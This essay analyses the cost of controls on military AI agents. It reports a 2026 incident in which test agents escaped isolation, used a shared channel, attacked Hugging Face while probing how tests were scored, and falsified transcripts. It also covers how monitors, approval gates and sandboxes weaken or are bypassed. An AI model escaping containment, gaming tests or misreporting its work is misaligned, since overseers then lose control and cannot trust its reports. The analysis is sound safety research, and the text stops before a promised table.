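# Will militaries keep costly controls on AI agents in wartime?

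## Military AI agents and the cost of controlling them

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as software, databases or networks. A chatbot answers a question and stops, but an agent given the goal of locating a convoy can search a database, find the answer incomplete, point a sensor at the road and keep going until it has a result. The US military already uses agents for office work, is bringing them into intelligence and targeting, and is training them for cyber operations. Because agents can also do things that nobody wanted, armed forces limit and monitor what they do. These precautions take time and staff and make agents less useful. In a war, time and staff are scarce, and armed forces can less easily give up useful capabilities.

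Suppose a headquarters has an agent that reads incoming intelligence and proposes new tasks for surveillance drones, and an officer must approve each task. Approval takes two minutes on a quiet night. During an offensive, requests pile up and it takes half an hour, by which time the vehicles the drone was meant to watch have left. The staff believe, on little evidence, that the enemy's agent acts without human approval. Someone proposes letting their own agent do the same until the offensive is over. The questions are whether the commander would agree and, if so, whether the approval rule would ever be restored.

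### What counts as a control

An affordance is something an agent is able to do because of the tools, permissions and connections people have given it. The agent in that headquarters can move drones only if someone has linked it to the software that flies them. Propensity is how likely an agent is to act against its instructions when it is able to. An agent that is likely to disobey can usually do little harm if it has no connections. Access to weapons makes even a well-behaved agent dangerous, because a single mistake can do great damage.

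An agent failure occurs when an agent acts outside its authority or against its user's purpose. The cause may be a simple error. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, Illia Pashkov, the founder of an AI company, gave the example of a firm whose agent wiped a live database. The cause may also be misalignment, in which training has left the system with aims its makers did not intend. An enemy may also manipulate the agent, for instance by planting false instructions in material it reads.

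A control, in the sense that matters here, is a limit on an agent's affordances, or monitoring of its actions, that reduces harm without relying on the agent's good behaviour. Cutting a network connection is a control. So is an approval gate, a point at which the agent must wait for a person or another system to approve an action. A model's own trained refusals are not, because they are part of the behaviour in doubt. A rough formula shows where controls act:

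expected harm = (chance that the agent attempts a harmful act) × (chance that nothing stops it) × (damage if it succeeds)

Training tries to shrink the first term, which is propensity. Controls work on the other two. If the agent has no route to the drone software, the second term is zero for that act, however bad the first may be. A monitor that catches nine attempts in ten cuts the expected harm by 90 per cent whether attempts are common or rare. (That holds only if the monitor's catch rate stays put. An agent that misbehaves on purpose may choose the moment when the monitor is weakest, so a rate that testers measured on clumsy errors can't simply be carried over.)

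An AI agent's track record is evidence of whether it can be trusted, but controls are for the situations that record doesn't cover. War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* argues roughly for dropping controls on agents that prove trustworthy. It says commanders should treat agents as they treat subordinates: qualify them on real missions, watch how they perform when out of contact with headquarters, and take responsibility for the risk. The argument has some merit, since no military can supervise everything forever. But the same essay notes how uneven agents' records are. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, solved a robotics task worth 30 hours of expert work in six attempts out of six, and failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An agent's success on one mission is therefore weaker evidence that it will succeed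 on a similar one than a sergeant's would be. A record from exercises also doesn't show how the agent performs when a real enemy is trying to corrupt its inputs.

### The price

*Control Tax* (Terekhov et al., 2025) defines the control tax as the operational and financial cost of building control measures into AI systems. For a military, this tax is the usefulness, time, staff and money it gives up to keep an agent under control. Lost time matters a great deal because a force at war has to make and carry out decisions at a certain rate, called its tempo.

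A wait for approval matters more when the work itself is faster. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's generative-AI task force, described two agents in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. One, which his team developed beside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. The other cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. A ten-minute wait for approval would cancel about 0.2% of the time saved on the cyber workflow, too little to fight over, but more than half of the time saved on the report. The figures are the builder's own and neither agent was choosing targets, but the pattern is general. The approving officer takes as long as before, so as the agent gets faster, approval accounts for nearly all of the remaining delay.

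A force that finds a control too burdensome can issue a waiver, a formal decision to suspend the control temporarily or permanently. The control can also lapse, meaning it stays in the rules but no longer changes what happens, as when an overloaded officer approves every request without reading it. A waiver leaves a signed document, while a lapse is harder to see from outside the force, and perhaps from inside too.

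### What the US military has fielded

Most of the agents in the US military do paperwork. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, opened in December 2025 and had 1.7 million users by September 2026, in a workforce of about three million (Fortune, 2026). Staff can build their own agents on it. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee on 14 May 2026 that the platform had deployed over 60,000 agents. His examples in *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) were agents that search the US Code or give guidance on the law of armed conflict.

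Other officials gave different totals within the same few weeks. On 23 April a deputy assistant secretary put the total at 100,000, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). On 1 May the department claimed "hundreds of thousands". None of them explained what they were counting, and rounding can't explain the gap. The lower figure comes from formal testimony, which is a reason to prefer it. The totals also reveal little about how much the agents are used. Williams reports in *Pentagon staff embracing vibe coding* that there are more than 100,000 agents and about 25,000 sessions a day, all on unclassified networks. If each session runs one agent, at least three quarters of the agents are idle on an average day.

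For control, the lack of a precise count of agents matters more than how many there are. A defence intelligence security official told Defense One that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. This is tolerable for agents that draft reports, because the worst thing such an agent can do may be to send a wrong document to Congress.

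AI agents may move from unclassified to classified networks. In March 2026 Emil Michael, under secretary for research and engineering at the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), said that the department was starting with unclassified networks and would then "get to classified and top secret", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026). On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put their AI on networks that carry secret and more highly classified data. The department's announcement, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, refers to "AI capabilities" on those networks but doesn't mention agents there. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports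 that some of the companies were still settling contract details and that the department gave no date for when the models would be available. The agreements made it possible to put agents on classified networks, but they aren't evidence that many were running there in May.

Agent Network is much closer to weapons. The Department of War announced it on 25 June 2026 as one of seven projects under its January 2026 AI strategy. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the system does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The department also promised rigorous testing and oversight but described neither. According to MeriTalk's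 *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, work begins with military decision-making and predictive targeting, and units are meant to draw agents from a common network instead of building their own.

How widely commanders use Agent Network is not public, but it could expand among the many people who already use related software. It builds on command-and-control work by the company Palantir that also underlies the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for targeting and battle management. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that Maven had over 50,000 users when Stanley testified in May, after heavy use in the Iran war, and more than 100,000 by September.

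Army Cyber Command, which secures the Army's networks and attacks those of adversaries, is the clearest public case of a military deciding week by week how much control to keep over AI agents. In April 2026 it set up a task force to train agents for roles such as network analyst. The agents practise in a sealed test environment and over time move to the Army's live network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in October that all of this work still had a human in the loop. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. Eubank also said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, which suggests why the command might be tempted to let agents work unsupervised.

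Eubank said the command writes its guardrails from what its human operators have learned, then asks "how do we incrementally reduce the guardrails over time?" (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). He also said that so far none of the agents had strayed, and credited a tight framework. That is encouraging, but these agents have narrow roles and people check their work daily, so their record doesn't show how they would behave without those checks.

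The same command is also seeking agents that would work with much less supervision. Contractor documents obtained by Biddle (2026) for *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* describe a programme for agents that would find and disable adversaries' computer systems. The project page requires that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", and the design has it report back as little as possible, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). It isn't known whether a working version exists, but the requirement illustrates a control tax that includes more than delay. An agent that keeps reporting to its headquarters is easier for the enemy to find, so monitoring works against the mission.

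### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its models on cybersecurity tasks when agents running on them escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to attack it. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had discovered a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many agents had received impossible tasks because of an oversight in the test. The attack grew out of their efforts to learn how the test was scored, and agents joined it while recognising that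 it was outside their assigned work.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in those tests, so the attackers were a small minority. But well over half of the agents that had found the shared channel joined the attack. That is partly a selection effect, since the agents looking for a way around the test were the ones likely to find the channel. Still, a low overall rate of misbehaviour may partly reflect how few agents came across the opportunity. An evaluator who sees only the overall rate could mistake a lack of opportunity for a tendency to behave well.

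METR acknowledges that it delegated much of the reading of around 1,300 extremely long transcripts to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. A small fraction of the activity was also missing from the data. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions except where its report notes otherwise. The headline counts are probably accurate to the nearest hundred or so, but the account of why agents acted as they did is less certain.

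The incident does not show how often military agents would act outside their authority. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and the models were running under reduced safeguards. An agent that fills in travel forms on GenAI.mil shares almost none of those conditions. An offensive cyber agent shares more of them, because its job is to break into computers and a model that refused to do so would be useless. The incident does establish that agents can act far outside their authority without being manipulated by an enemy or ordered to attack, which is enough to make controls worth considering wherever agents are able to do dangerous things.

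The controls also failed in this case. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but they got out through infrastructure they shared. METR also found that agents had falsified, on a small scale, parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. A military that relies on monitoring would want to store the record of an agent's actions where the agent can't write to it. That takes more equipment and staff, which adds to the tax.

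### Whether a person at the end is enough

The official assurance about Agent Network is that a commander makes every decision. Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, thinks that assurances of this kind miss the place where the judgement happens. Her subject is agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and their use in data fusion, the merging of reports from many sensors and sources into one picture. In Davidovic (2026), *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, she argues that the features which make such agents attractive to militaries are the same ones that empty human judgement of its effect. (The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.)

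She identifies four features. The first is initiative, which means the agent can task another sensor when it lacks confidence, without going back to the operator, and can decide when to ask for help. The second is interpretation, the ability to read a drone feed, an intercepted message and a patrol report together and resolve the conflicts between them. The third is goal-directedness. Given an order to maintain air superiority over a sector, the agent breaks it into sub-goals and reorders them when a new radar track appears. The fourth is dynamic memory, which lets the agent raise its estimate of a threat because a similar pattern once came before an ambush.

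Each of these saves a commander time, and each moves a decision from a person to the agent. Even a written rule about when to consult a human depends on how the model interprets it. The agent turns the commander's intent into sub-goals that the commander never sees. Because of something in its memory, the agent may respond differently to two situations that look identical to an observer, who can't easily tell whether the agent knew more or made a mistake.

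Davidovic then sets a low bar for human judgement, which must form at least part of the explanation of why an outcome occurred. A force usually hits one building rather than another because of the data that identified it. If an agent selected and weighed that data, the agent's work explains most of the choice, and the approving officer's judgement hardly figures in the explanation. She compares this to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer passed on the evidence against him and left out his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the police officer's omission explains the wrongful charge.

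She considers several objections. One is that people exercise judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. She replies that once the agent has broken down the goal and revised its plan, neither the developer's intent nor the commander's explains the result. Another objection, which she calls serious, is that people could watch the agent as it works. She answers that the agent would process too much, too quickly, for a person to follow without relying on another AI system. The person would then be judging whether the agents perform well rather than whether this is the right target. She leaves open whether such oversight would be enough.

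Davidovic's argument is conceptual, and she says it is unclear how far militaries have gone with such uses. She uses Anduril's Lattice, a battle-management platform, to show what an agent might do, but notes that there is no public evidence that Lattice has a language-model agent at its core. She doesn't fully answer the fair objection that commanders have always relied on information filtered by others, and nobody concluded that a general with an intelligence staff exercised no judgement. Her best answer is probably that people used to do the filtering, and a court or a superior could question them, as they could the police officer in her own example. That supports her worry about responsibility but does less to show that the resulting strikes would be worse.

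Her advice fits well with the idea of control described above. She thinks a ban on these uses is unrealistic, and warns that a nominal human sign-off will draw attention away from measures that work. She prefers measures such as better testing and building parts of the agent's control software so that no language model interprets them. A fixed limit of that kind holds however the model interprets its instructions.

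If she is even partly right, the controls that are easiest to keep in a war may miss errors that only slower checks would catch. An approval gate just before the strike takes fairly little time, since the officer looks at a screen and says yes or no, and it stops strikes that look wrong from what is on the screen. But it can't catch an error if the agent left the relevant information off the screen. To check for that, the officer would have to go back to the raw reports, which takes the hours that the military acquired the agent to save.

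## Working out what each control costs in combat

Controls on an agent use up different resources. An approval gate takes officers' time and delays the action. Taking away an agent's access to the drone software causes no delay, but someone else then has to move the drones. A planner needs to know what a control uses up and whether the force will be short of it in battle. Most of the measurements from 2025 and 2026 come from software companies whose agents write code. They are good evidence of how reviewers and monitors perform under load, but weaker evidence about a headquarters, where the reviewers are officers and a mistake can kill people.

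### What a force gives up for each control

When a military restricts an agent's permissions, it loses the work the agent could have done with the permissions it removes. The agent's remaining tasks take no longer than before, and the restriction still works under jamming because it doesn't depend on any message getting through.

Users dislike such limits enough to work around them. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox, an enclosed area where it can edit certain files and run commands without reaching the network. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that a separate approval policy sets when the agent must ask to go further. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that these limits frustrate users and often make long unattended jobs impossible. Some users switch the sandbox off. A sizeable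 minority inside OpenAI had pre-approved every command beginning with the word "python", which lets the agent do most of what the computer can. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had written standing permissions for commands by June 2026. A soldier usually can't rewrite an agent's permissions, but whoever administers the system for the unit may be able to, and will hear the same complaints.

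Network isolation goes further by cutting the agent off from all outside systems. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, writes that even an AI with general human-level intelligence or better would have no reliable way across an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from any network. The agents that broke into Hugging Face never faced a true air gap. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because engineers must configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. An isolated targeting agent would also have to work from whatever data someone last carried in, so it could use day-old data to target a bridge but not a moving column of vehicles.

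Approval gates slow work and require reviewers. Data from Anthropic's team and enterprise customers gives a rough idea of the effect. Users who replaced manual approval with automated review completed about 25 per cent more code changes. The gate probably accounts for only part of the difference, because these users chose to switch and may have been more productive anyway.

The protection a gate provides also varies. Anthropic had an outside firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise and slipped one clearly dangerous command into each tester's approval requests. The testers stopped it 13.6 per cent of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, and Anthropic was arguing for its automated alternative. An officer approving a strike would surely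 look harder. The decline with repetition is more likely to carry over, so a reviewer late in a shift may cause the same delay as before while providing less than a third of the protection.

Automated review replaces the officer with a program, often a second AI model, that approves or blocks each action that needs approval. In an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues report that 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewing model checked the other 720 and blocked 7, and the agent found a safer route for 4 of those. The remaining 3 waited for a person, whereas manual approval would have stopped all 720.

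The main drawbacks of automated review are the computing it needs, the false alarms that block harmless actions, and the dangerous actions it misses. Anthropic measured the trade-off in a two-stage system. A fast first filter, tuned to be cautious, blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. A slower second stage, which re-examined only the blocked actions, reduced that to 0.4 per cent. But it also cleared some dangerous actions that the first stage had blocked, which raised the share getting through from 6.6 to 17 per cent. The 17 per cent figure is based on 52 real cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In a battle, commanders would notice every false alarm but few of the misses, so they would probably press for the setting with fewer false alarms.

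In *SARC*, a proposal for building legal obligations into agents, Besanson (2026) argues against using one language model to check another. A call to a strong model can take tens of seconds, whereas a fixed rule, such as holding any purchase above €50,000, runs in milliseconds and gives the same answer every time. He is right about consistency but too pessimistic about speed, because a model can check faster if it gives only a one-word answer, as Anthropic's first filter does. A fixed rule can keep a drone inside a boundary, but it can't determine whether a convoy is the one the commander meant. That requires a person or a model, and a model needs computing power close to the agent if the link to headquarters may fail.

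Logging barely slows the agent, because the agent doesn't wait for anyone to read the record. Logs take up storage and, later, analysts' hours. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents work with other organisations' agents, recommends tools to search and summarise logs. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) wants every AI-assisted recommendation to carry its time, model version, thresholds and supporting evidence. She argues that without records commanders can't diagnose mistakes or refine tactics, which makes logging the only control here with an obvious military benefit of its own. But a log can't stop the action it records. An agent that has to stay hidden can't keep sending its log home, and a log kept on a drone is lost with the drone.

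The power to shut an agent down does little to hinder a force until someone uses it. The force then loses whatever the agent was doing, which may leave surveillance half arranged. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also lists milder steps, such as pausing a workflow, revoking access to a tool or reversing actions that the agent has prepared but not completed. All of them require a message to reach the agent or the systems it uses.

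A designer therefore has to decide what a remote agent does when the link fails. If it carries on, its own side can't shut it down while the link is jammed, but if it stops, the enemy can stop it by jamming. The same choice arises when a request at an approval gate gets no answer. Besanson's "fail-safe default" is for the system to refuse any action that no operator can review in time. In his main example, company purchasing, the worst result of refusing is usually a late order, but for an agent helping to defend a ship, refusing to act may be the most dangerous option.

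### Why the same gate is slower in war

Even if the officers at an approval gate work exactly as fast as they did in peacetime, requests will wait longer in war. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why. Suppose requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and a single reviewing team can clear an average of μ an hour. As long as λ is smaller than μ,

average time from request to decision = 1 / (μ − λ)

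The delay depends on the gap between the two rates, so it rises slowly at first and then very fast as the gap narrows. The table uses illustrative numbers for a team that can clear 30 requests an hour. The last column gives the share of requests that take longer than 15 minutes, which matters if a vehicle stays where the drone saw it for only 15 minutes.

| Requests per hour | Average time to a decision | Share taking over 15 minutes |
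|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 minutes | under 1% |
| 20 | 6 minutes | 8% |
| 25 | 12 minutes | 29% |
| 28 | 30 minutes | 61% |
| 29 | 60 minutes | 78% |
| 30 or more | grows without limit | nearly all, eventually |

When requests rise from 20 an hour to 29, the work increases by 45 per cent but the delay increases tenfold. This pattern could explain why the headquarters took two minutes to approve requests on a quiet night and half an hour in an offensive, with about 28 requests an hour at the height of the fighting. Its approvals could have slowed this much without the officers becoming any slower or more cautious.

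The team can't keep up with more than 30 requests an hour. If 40 arrive every hour for six hours, 60 are waiting at the end, and a new request will wait two hours. If arrivals then drop to 20 an hour, the team needs another six hours to clear the backlog, so a six-hour surge causes twelve hours of delays.

Extra reviewers greatly shorten delays when requests arrive almost as fast as the team can clear them. If the team could clear 60 requests an hour instead of 30, the average delay at 29 arrivals an hour would fall from 60 minutes to about 2. Adding a second team of the same size to the same queue would reduce it to about 2.6 minutes. In peacetime that second team would have almost nothing to do, which makes it easy to cut from a budget.

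The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times follow a particular pattern (many short and a few long), and that the team takes requests in order. It also assumes that no request expires and that reviewers keep to the same pace. None of these assumptions holds in combat. Requests come in bursts, which makes the waits longer. But the formula gives the long-run average, and at 29 requests an hour the queue would take days to reach it, so one busy evening at that rate would do less harm than the table suggests. Taking urgent requests first would shorten their waits and lengthen the waits for the rest.

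The wait for a review depends on how much review times vary, as well as on their average. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a human team that checks AI-assisted work, where undetected errors come back later as extra work. A strike approved on bad data might similarly lead to a damage assessment, a second strike and an investigation. In the model, AI help can cut the average human time per task and still make the average wait longer, because a few tasks take up a great deal of attention. Under the standard formula for queues with one server, tripling the variance of review times while their average stays the same can double the wait before a review begins.

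The least realistic assumption is that reviewers keep to the same pace. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that drew a written comment from a human fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review replaced the missing human review. If everyone had kept reviewing as before, a huge backlog should have formed. Delay did rise, but modestly, with AI-written changes taking about 20 per cent longer than comparable ones to get from first human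 review to acceptance.

A similar pattern appears in public software projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that humans reviewed about 80 per cent of code changes that showed no trace of AI. For the contributors whose work shows the most automation, which it calls fleet operators, the rate fell below 30 per cent. Some of this gap reflects who these contributors are, since humans reviewed only about half of their changes even before AI agents came into use.

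So the queue gives the delay a gate causes when officers keep operating it properly. If a gate gets too slow, people may well stop operating it properly, which shortens the delay but lets the control lapse. He and his colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to reverse, which may mean that many of the lost reviews weren't catching much. They warn that this measure misses many kinds of defect. It also comes from a business where people can reverse a bad decision the following week.

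*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system must slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. This is sensible for a company, but in an offensive these remedies take time, working agents and staff, all of which the commander is already short of.

### Confining the cost to dangerous actions

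Most of what an agent does is harmless, so a force needn't apply expensive checks to all of it. If only a small share of actions could cause serious harm, the checks could be very thorough and still add little overall. This is the best reply to the claim that controls are unaffordable in war, and the arithmetic behind it is simple:

added cost = share of actions checked × (cost of a checked action ÷ cost of an unchecked one − 1)

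If a check makes an action ten times as costly, applying it to every action raises the total cost by 900 per cent, while applying it to 1 per cent of actions raises the total by only 9 per cent.

Figures from civilian use make 1 per cent look reasonable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million actions by agents its customers had built, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. At that share, the tenfold check would add about 7 per cent. However, Anthropic's own model classified the actions, almost half of them were software engineering, and an irreversible action could be as minor as an email to a customer.

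More actions need checking than turn out to be dangerous. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer examined 720 of every 10,000 actions to find the 7 it blocked. If each examination had made an action ten times as costly, checking that 7.2 per cent of actions would have added 65 per cent to the total cost. A better rule for choosing which actions to examine would reduce that, but any dangerous action the rule classed as harmless would escape the check.

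Combat would almost certainly raise the share of an agent's actions that are dangerous. In peacetime a targeting agent mostly sorts reports and updates maps, but in an offensive it proposes strikes and moves armed drones. If 20 per cent of its actions were dangerous, the same check would add 180 per cent. The 20 per cent is illustrative, and nobody outside the armed forces can measure the real figure. Checking only the dangerous actions would still add only a fifth as much as checking everything. If the overhead is computing, a rich military can buy more.

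If the control takes up people's time, the 180 per cent figure greatly understates the burden, because requests queue. An agent might carry out 150 actions an hour, with a team that can clear 30 approval requests an hour. When 1 per cent of actions need approval, the team gets one or two requests an hour and answers each in about two minutes. At 20 per cent, it gets 30 an hour and the backlog grows without limit. These figures assume the agent doesn't speed up, though it probably would in a battle.

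An average delay taken over all actions also doesn't show which actions are delayed. The few that need approval may be the reason the force bought the agent. If an agent files 99 reports without delay and waits an hour for permission to make one strike, the average delay is only 36 seconds, but the commander still waits an hour for the strike.

People don't always check most where the risk is highest, either. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex, which included finding unknown flaws in software. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Vorwerck writes in *Running auto mode in production* that when agents run for hours or in parallel, human review of every command becomes the bottleneck.

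So the reply works well for an agent with many routine tasks and a few dangerous ones that arrive slowly. It works least well for an agent whose tasks are mainly dangerous, and a targeting agent in an offensive is close to that. Much depends on which actions the force gates, so a planner should test that choice against the expected wartime mix of actions.

### Which tasks can wait

Whether a delay matters depends on how long the opportunity lasts. The table compares the 6-minute and 60-minute averages from the queue with rough, illustrative time limits for several military tasks.

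| Task | Time available | 6-minute average wait | 60-minute average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepting a missile | seconds to minutes | usually too late | too late |
| Cutting off an intruder in a network | minutes to hours | the intruder may reach more computers | often too late |
| Striking a vehicle that stays put for 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 1 chance in 12 lost | nearly 4 in 5 lost |
| Striking a bridge | days | no effect | little effect |
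| Planning next week's supply convoys | a day or more | no effect | little effect |
| Planning a campaign | weeks | no effect | no effect |

Missile defence is the clearest case against an approval gate on every shot, and a gate may also give little protection there. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 civilians. Kreps recounts that investigators found the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed, and that operators misread ambiguous signals under stress. One disaster doesn't show that human judgement is worthless, since nobody keeps a comparable list of the times an operator correctly held fire. But a person with a minute to decide can't check much. Limits that a force sets in advance, such as the area in which a system may fire, add no delay during the attack.

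Cyber defence is less clear-cut. An intruder can spread while a request waits for approval, but many defensive actions, such as disconnecting one computer, are easy to undo, so an agent could take them first and report afterwards. Sweeping actions are riskier. Anthropic describes an incident in which its agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress, but an automated reviewer stopped it. A defensive agent that did something similar to a military network during a battle could cause more disruption than the intruder.

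Delay can also do harm by putting units out of step. Kreps imagines two allied teams in an exercise who receive the same surveillance feed. One fires as soon as its system recommends a strike, while the other waits for a human to review the recommendation. The result is a delayed strike, duplicated surveillance and wasted aircraft fuel. Measuring the delay at a single gate would not capture this harm, much of which would disappear if both teams followed the same rule, even a slow one.

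A force gains almost nothing by dropping approval gates in logistics and campaign planning. Weisiger suggests that fast decisions are worth less than enthusiasts think in combat too. Enemies respond to a battlefield advantage with countermeasures such as jamming and netting, and firepower destroys equipment so quickly that the rate of resupply limits what even a very capable AI can do. He is writing about wars between advanced militaries and grants that speed brings real gains. A ship with a missile coming at it still needs fast decisions. But if a brigade receives 200 attack drones a day and uses them all by evening, it won't destroy many more targets if approvals take two minutes instead of ten, and will mostly run out of drones earlier in the day.

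## Testing the claim that high stakes strip controls away

Many people who follow military AI expect armed forces to drop controls on agents in the wars where an agent failure would be worst. The argument is that controls reduce performance, that lower performance in war leads to losses and, at the extreme, defeat, and that the enemy uses fewer controls and so loses less performance. It seems to follow that the more a war matters, the less likely militaries are to keep controls that reduce performance.

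Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators, and their decisions are bad, but they're faster". He worried that the machines' speed would force others to copy them even if their decisions were bad. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, repeated Work's question to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025.

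Scharre calls this an arms race in speed. He compares it with financial markets, where algorithms trade in milliseconds, too fast for a person to step in. Exchanges can halt trading when prices swing too far, but he knows of no good way to do the same in a war. In his view, "the ultimate arbiter is what works on the battlefield". Yet he expects the change to take decades, partly because US officers are sceptical of AI's judgement and partly because militaries never really know what will work until they fight.

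Other writers have given similar warnings more recently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI if falling behind a rival seems unacceptable. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, describe a milder pressure on US forces, in which competition makes an institution less tolerant of deep evaluation. These arguments about incentives don't show how often officials give way to them.

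Each premise is partly true. Controls reduce performance, though in battle a fixed limit or a log reduces it far less than an approval gate does. Lost performance matters in war only when it changes a result, and Weisiger thinks people overestimate how often superior speed or intelligence would do that. He argues that both sides avoid being predictable, so even a perfect planner would lose a significant part of the time. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on the French and British failing to see the main attack in time. A cleverer planner might have found the best available gamble, but it could still have failed. The claim that the enemy is giving up less performance is usually a guess about how the enemy's software is configured.

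Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument covers only the drawbacks of controls and omits the damage they prevent. An agent that fails may bomb its own side's convoys or shut down its own side's network, and a military needs both more in a major war than in a small one.

### A limited budget for safety

A model from civilian AI development helps show which controls militaries would drop first. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer who will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and who chooses the measures that reduce risk most for each unit of usefulness lost.

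Redwood gives two reasons a developer might behave like this. A "rushed reasonable developer" worries about the risks as much as any critic does, but has a competitor close behind. Under "limited political will", the developer cares less about the risks, but people who care more, such as employees who might quit, can win concessions that don't burden it too much.

A headquarters in an offensive resembles the rushed developer. Suppose it has three controls on a targeting agent. A fixed boundary reduces strikes by 1 per cent, an automated reviewer by 3 per cent and an approval gate by 15 per cent. In a quiet month the commander will give up 20 per cent of strikes for safety, so the headquarters can keep all three. In the offensive the commander will give up only 5 per cent, so it drops the approval gate and keeps the other two. The figures are invented, but they show that a commander who will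 give up fewer strikes drops the most restrictive controls first and needn't drop them all.

Redwood adds that if extra capability brings diminishing returns, a more powerful developer will put more resources into safety. By the same logic, a force with a comfortable lead can keep controls that a force near defeat can't. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states racing to deploy risky technologies, the side that is behind is also the most tempted to cut corners on safety. It takes that gamble when it is very hostile to the leader and close to catching up. A military may therefore drop fewer controls in a huge war that is going well than in a small war that is going badly.

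### A test for a single control

How much a force should be willing to give up depends on what the failures would cost it. Take one control and suppose the force removes it for the whole war. Let v be the value of winning. Removal raises the chance of victory by g, so the gain is worth gv. Removal also adds a chance h of an agent failure. A failure costs the force a share k of the war's value, for instance by wrecking its supply system, plus an amount H of harm outside the war effort, such as damage to a neutral country. A force that counts all of this should remove the control only if

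gv > h(kv + H)

Dividing both sides by v gives

g > hk + hH/v

As the stakes rise, the last term shrinks because harm to outsiders matters less relative to victory. A control that protects only outsiders will therefore eventually fail the test. But the expected damage to the war effort itself, hk, doesn't depend on v. If hk is larger than g, the force should keep the control however much the war matters.

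Suppose removing an approval gate adds 3 percentage points to the chance of victory (g = 0.03) and brings a 10 per cent chance of a failure (h = 0.10). Let the outside harm be H = 1, with the war's value measured in the same units. The table shows how many percentage points removal would have to add to the force's chance of victory before it made sense.

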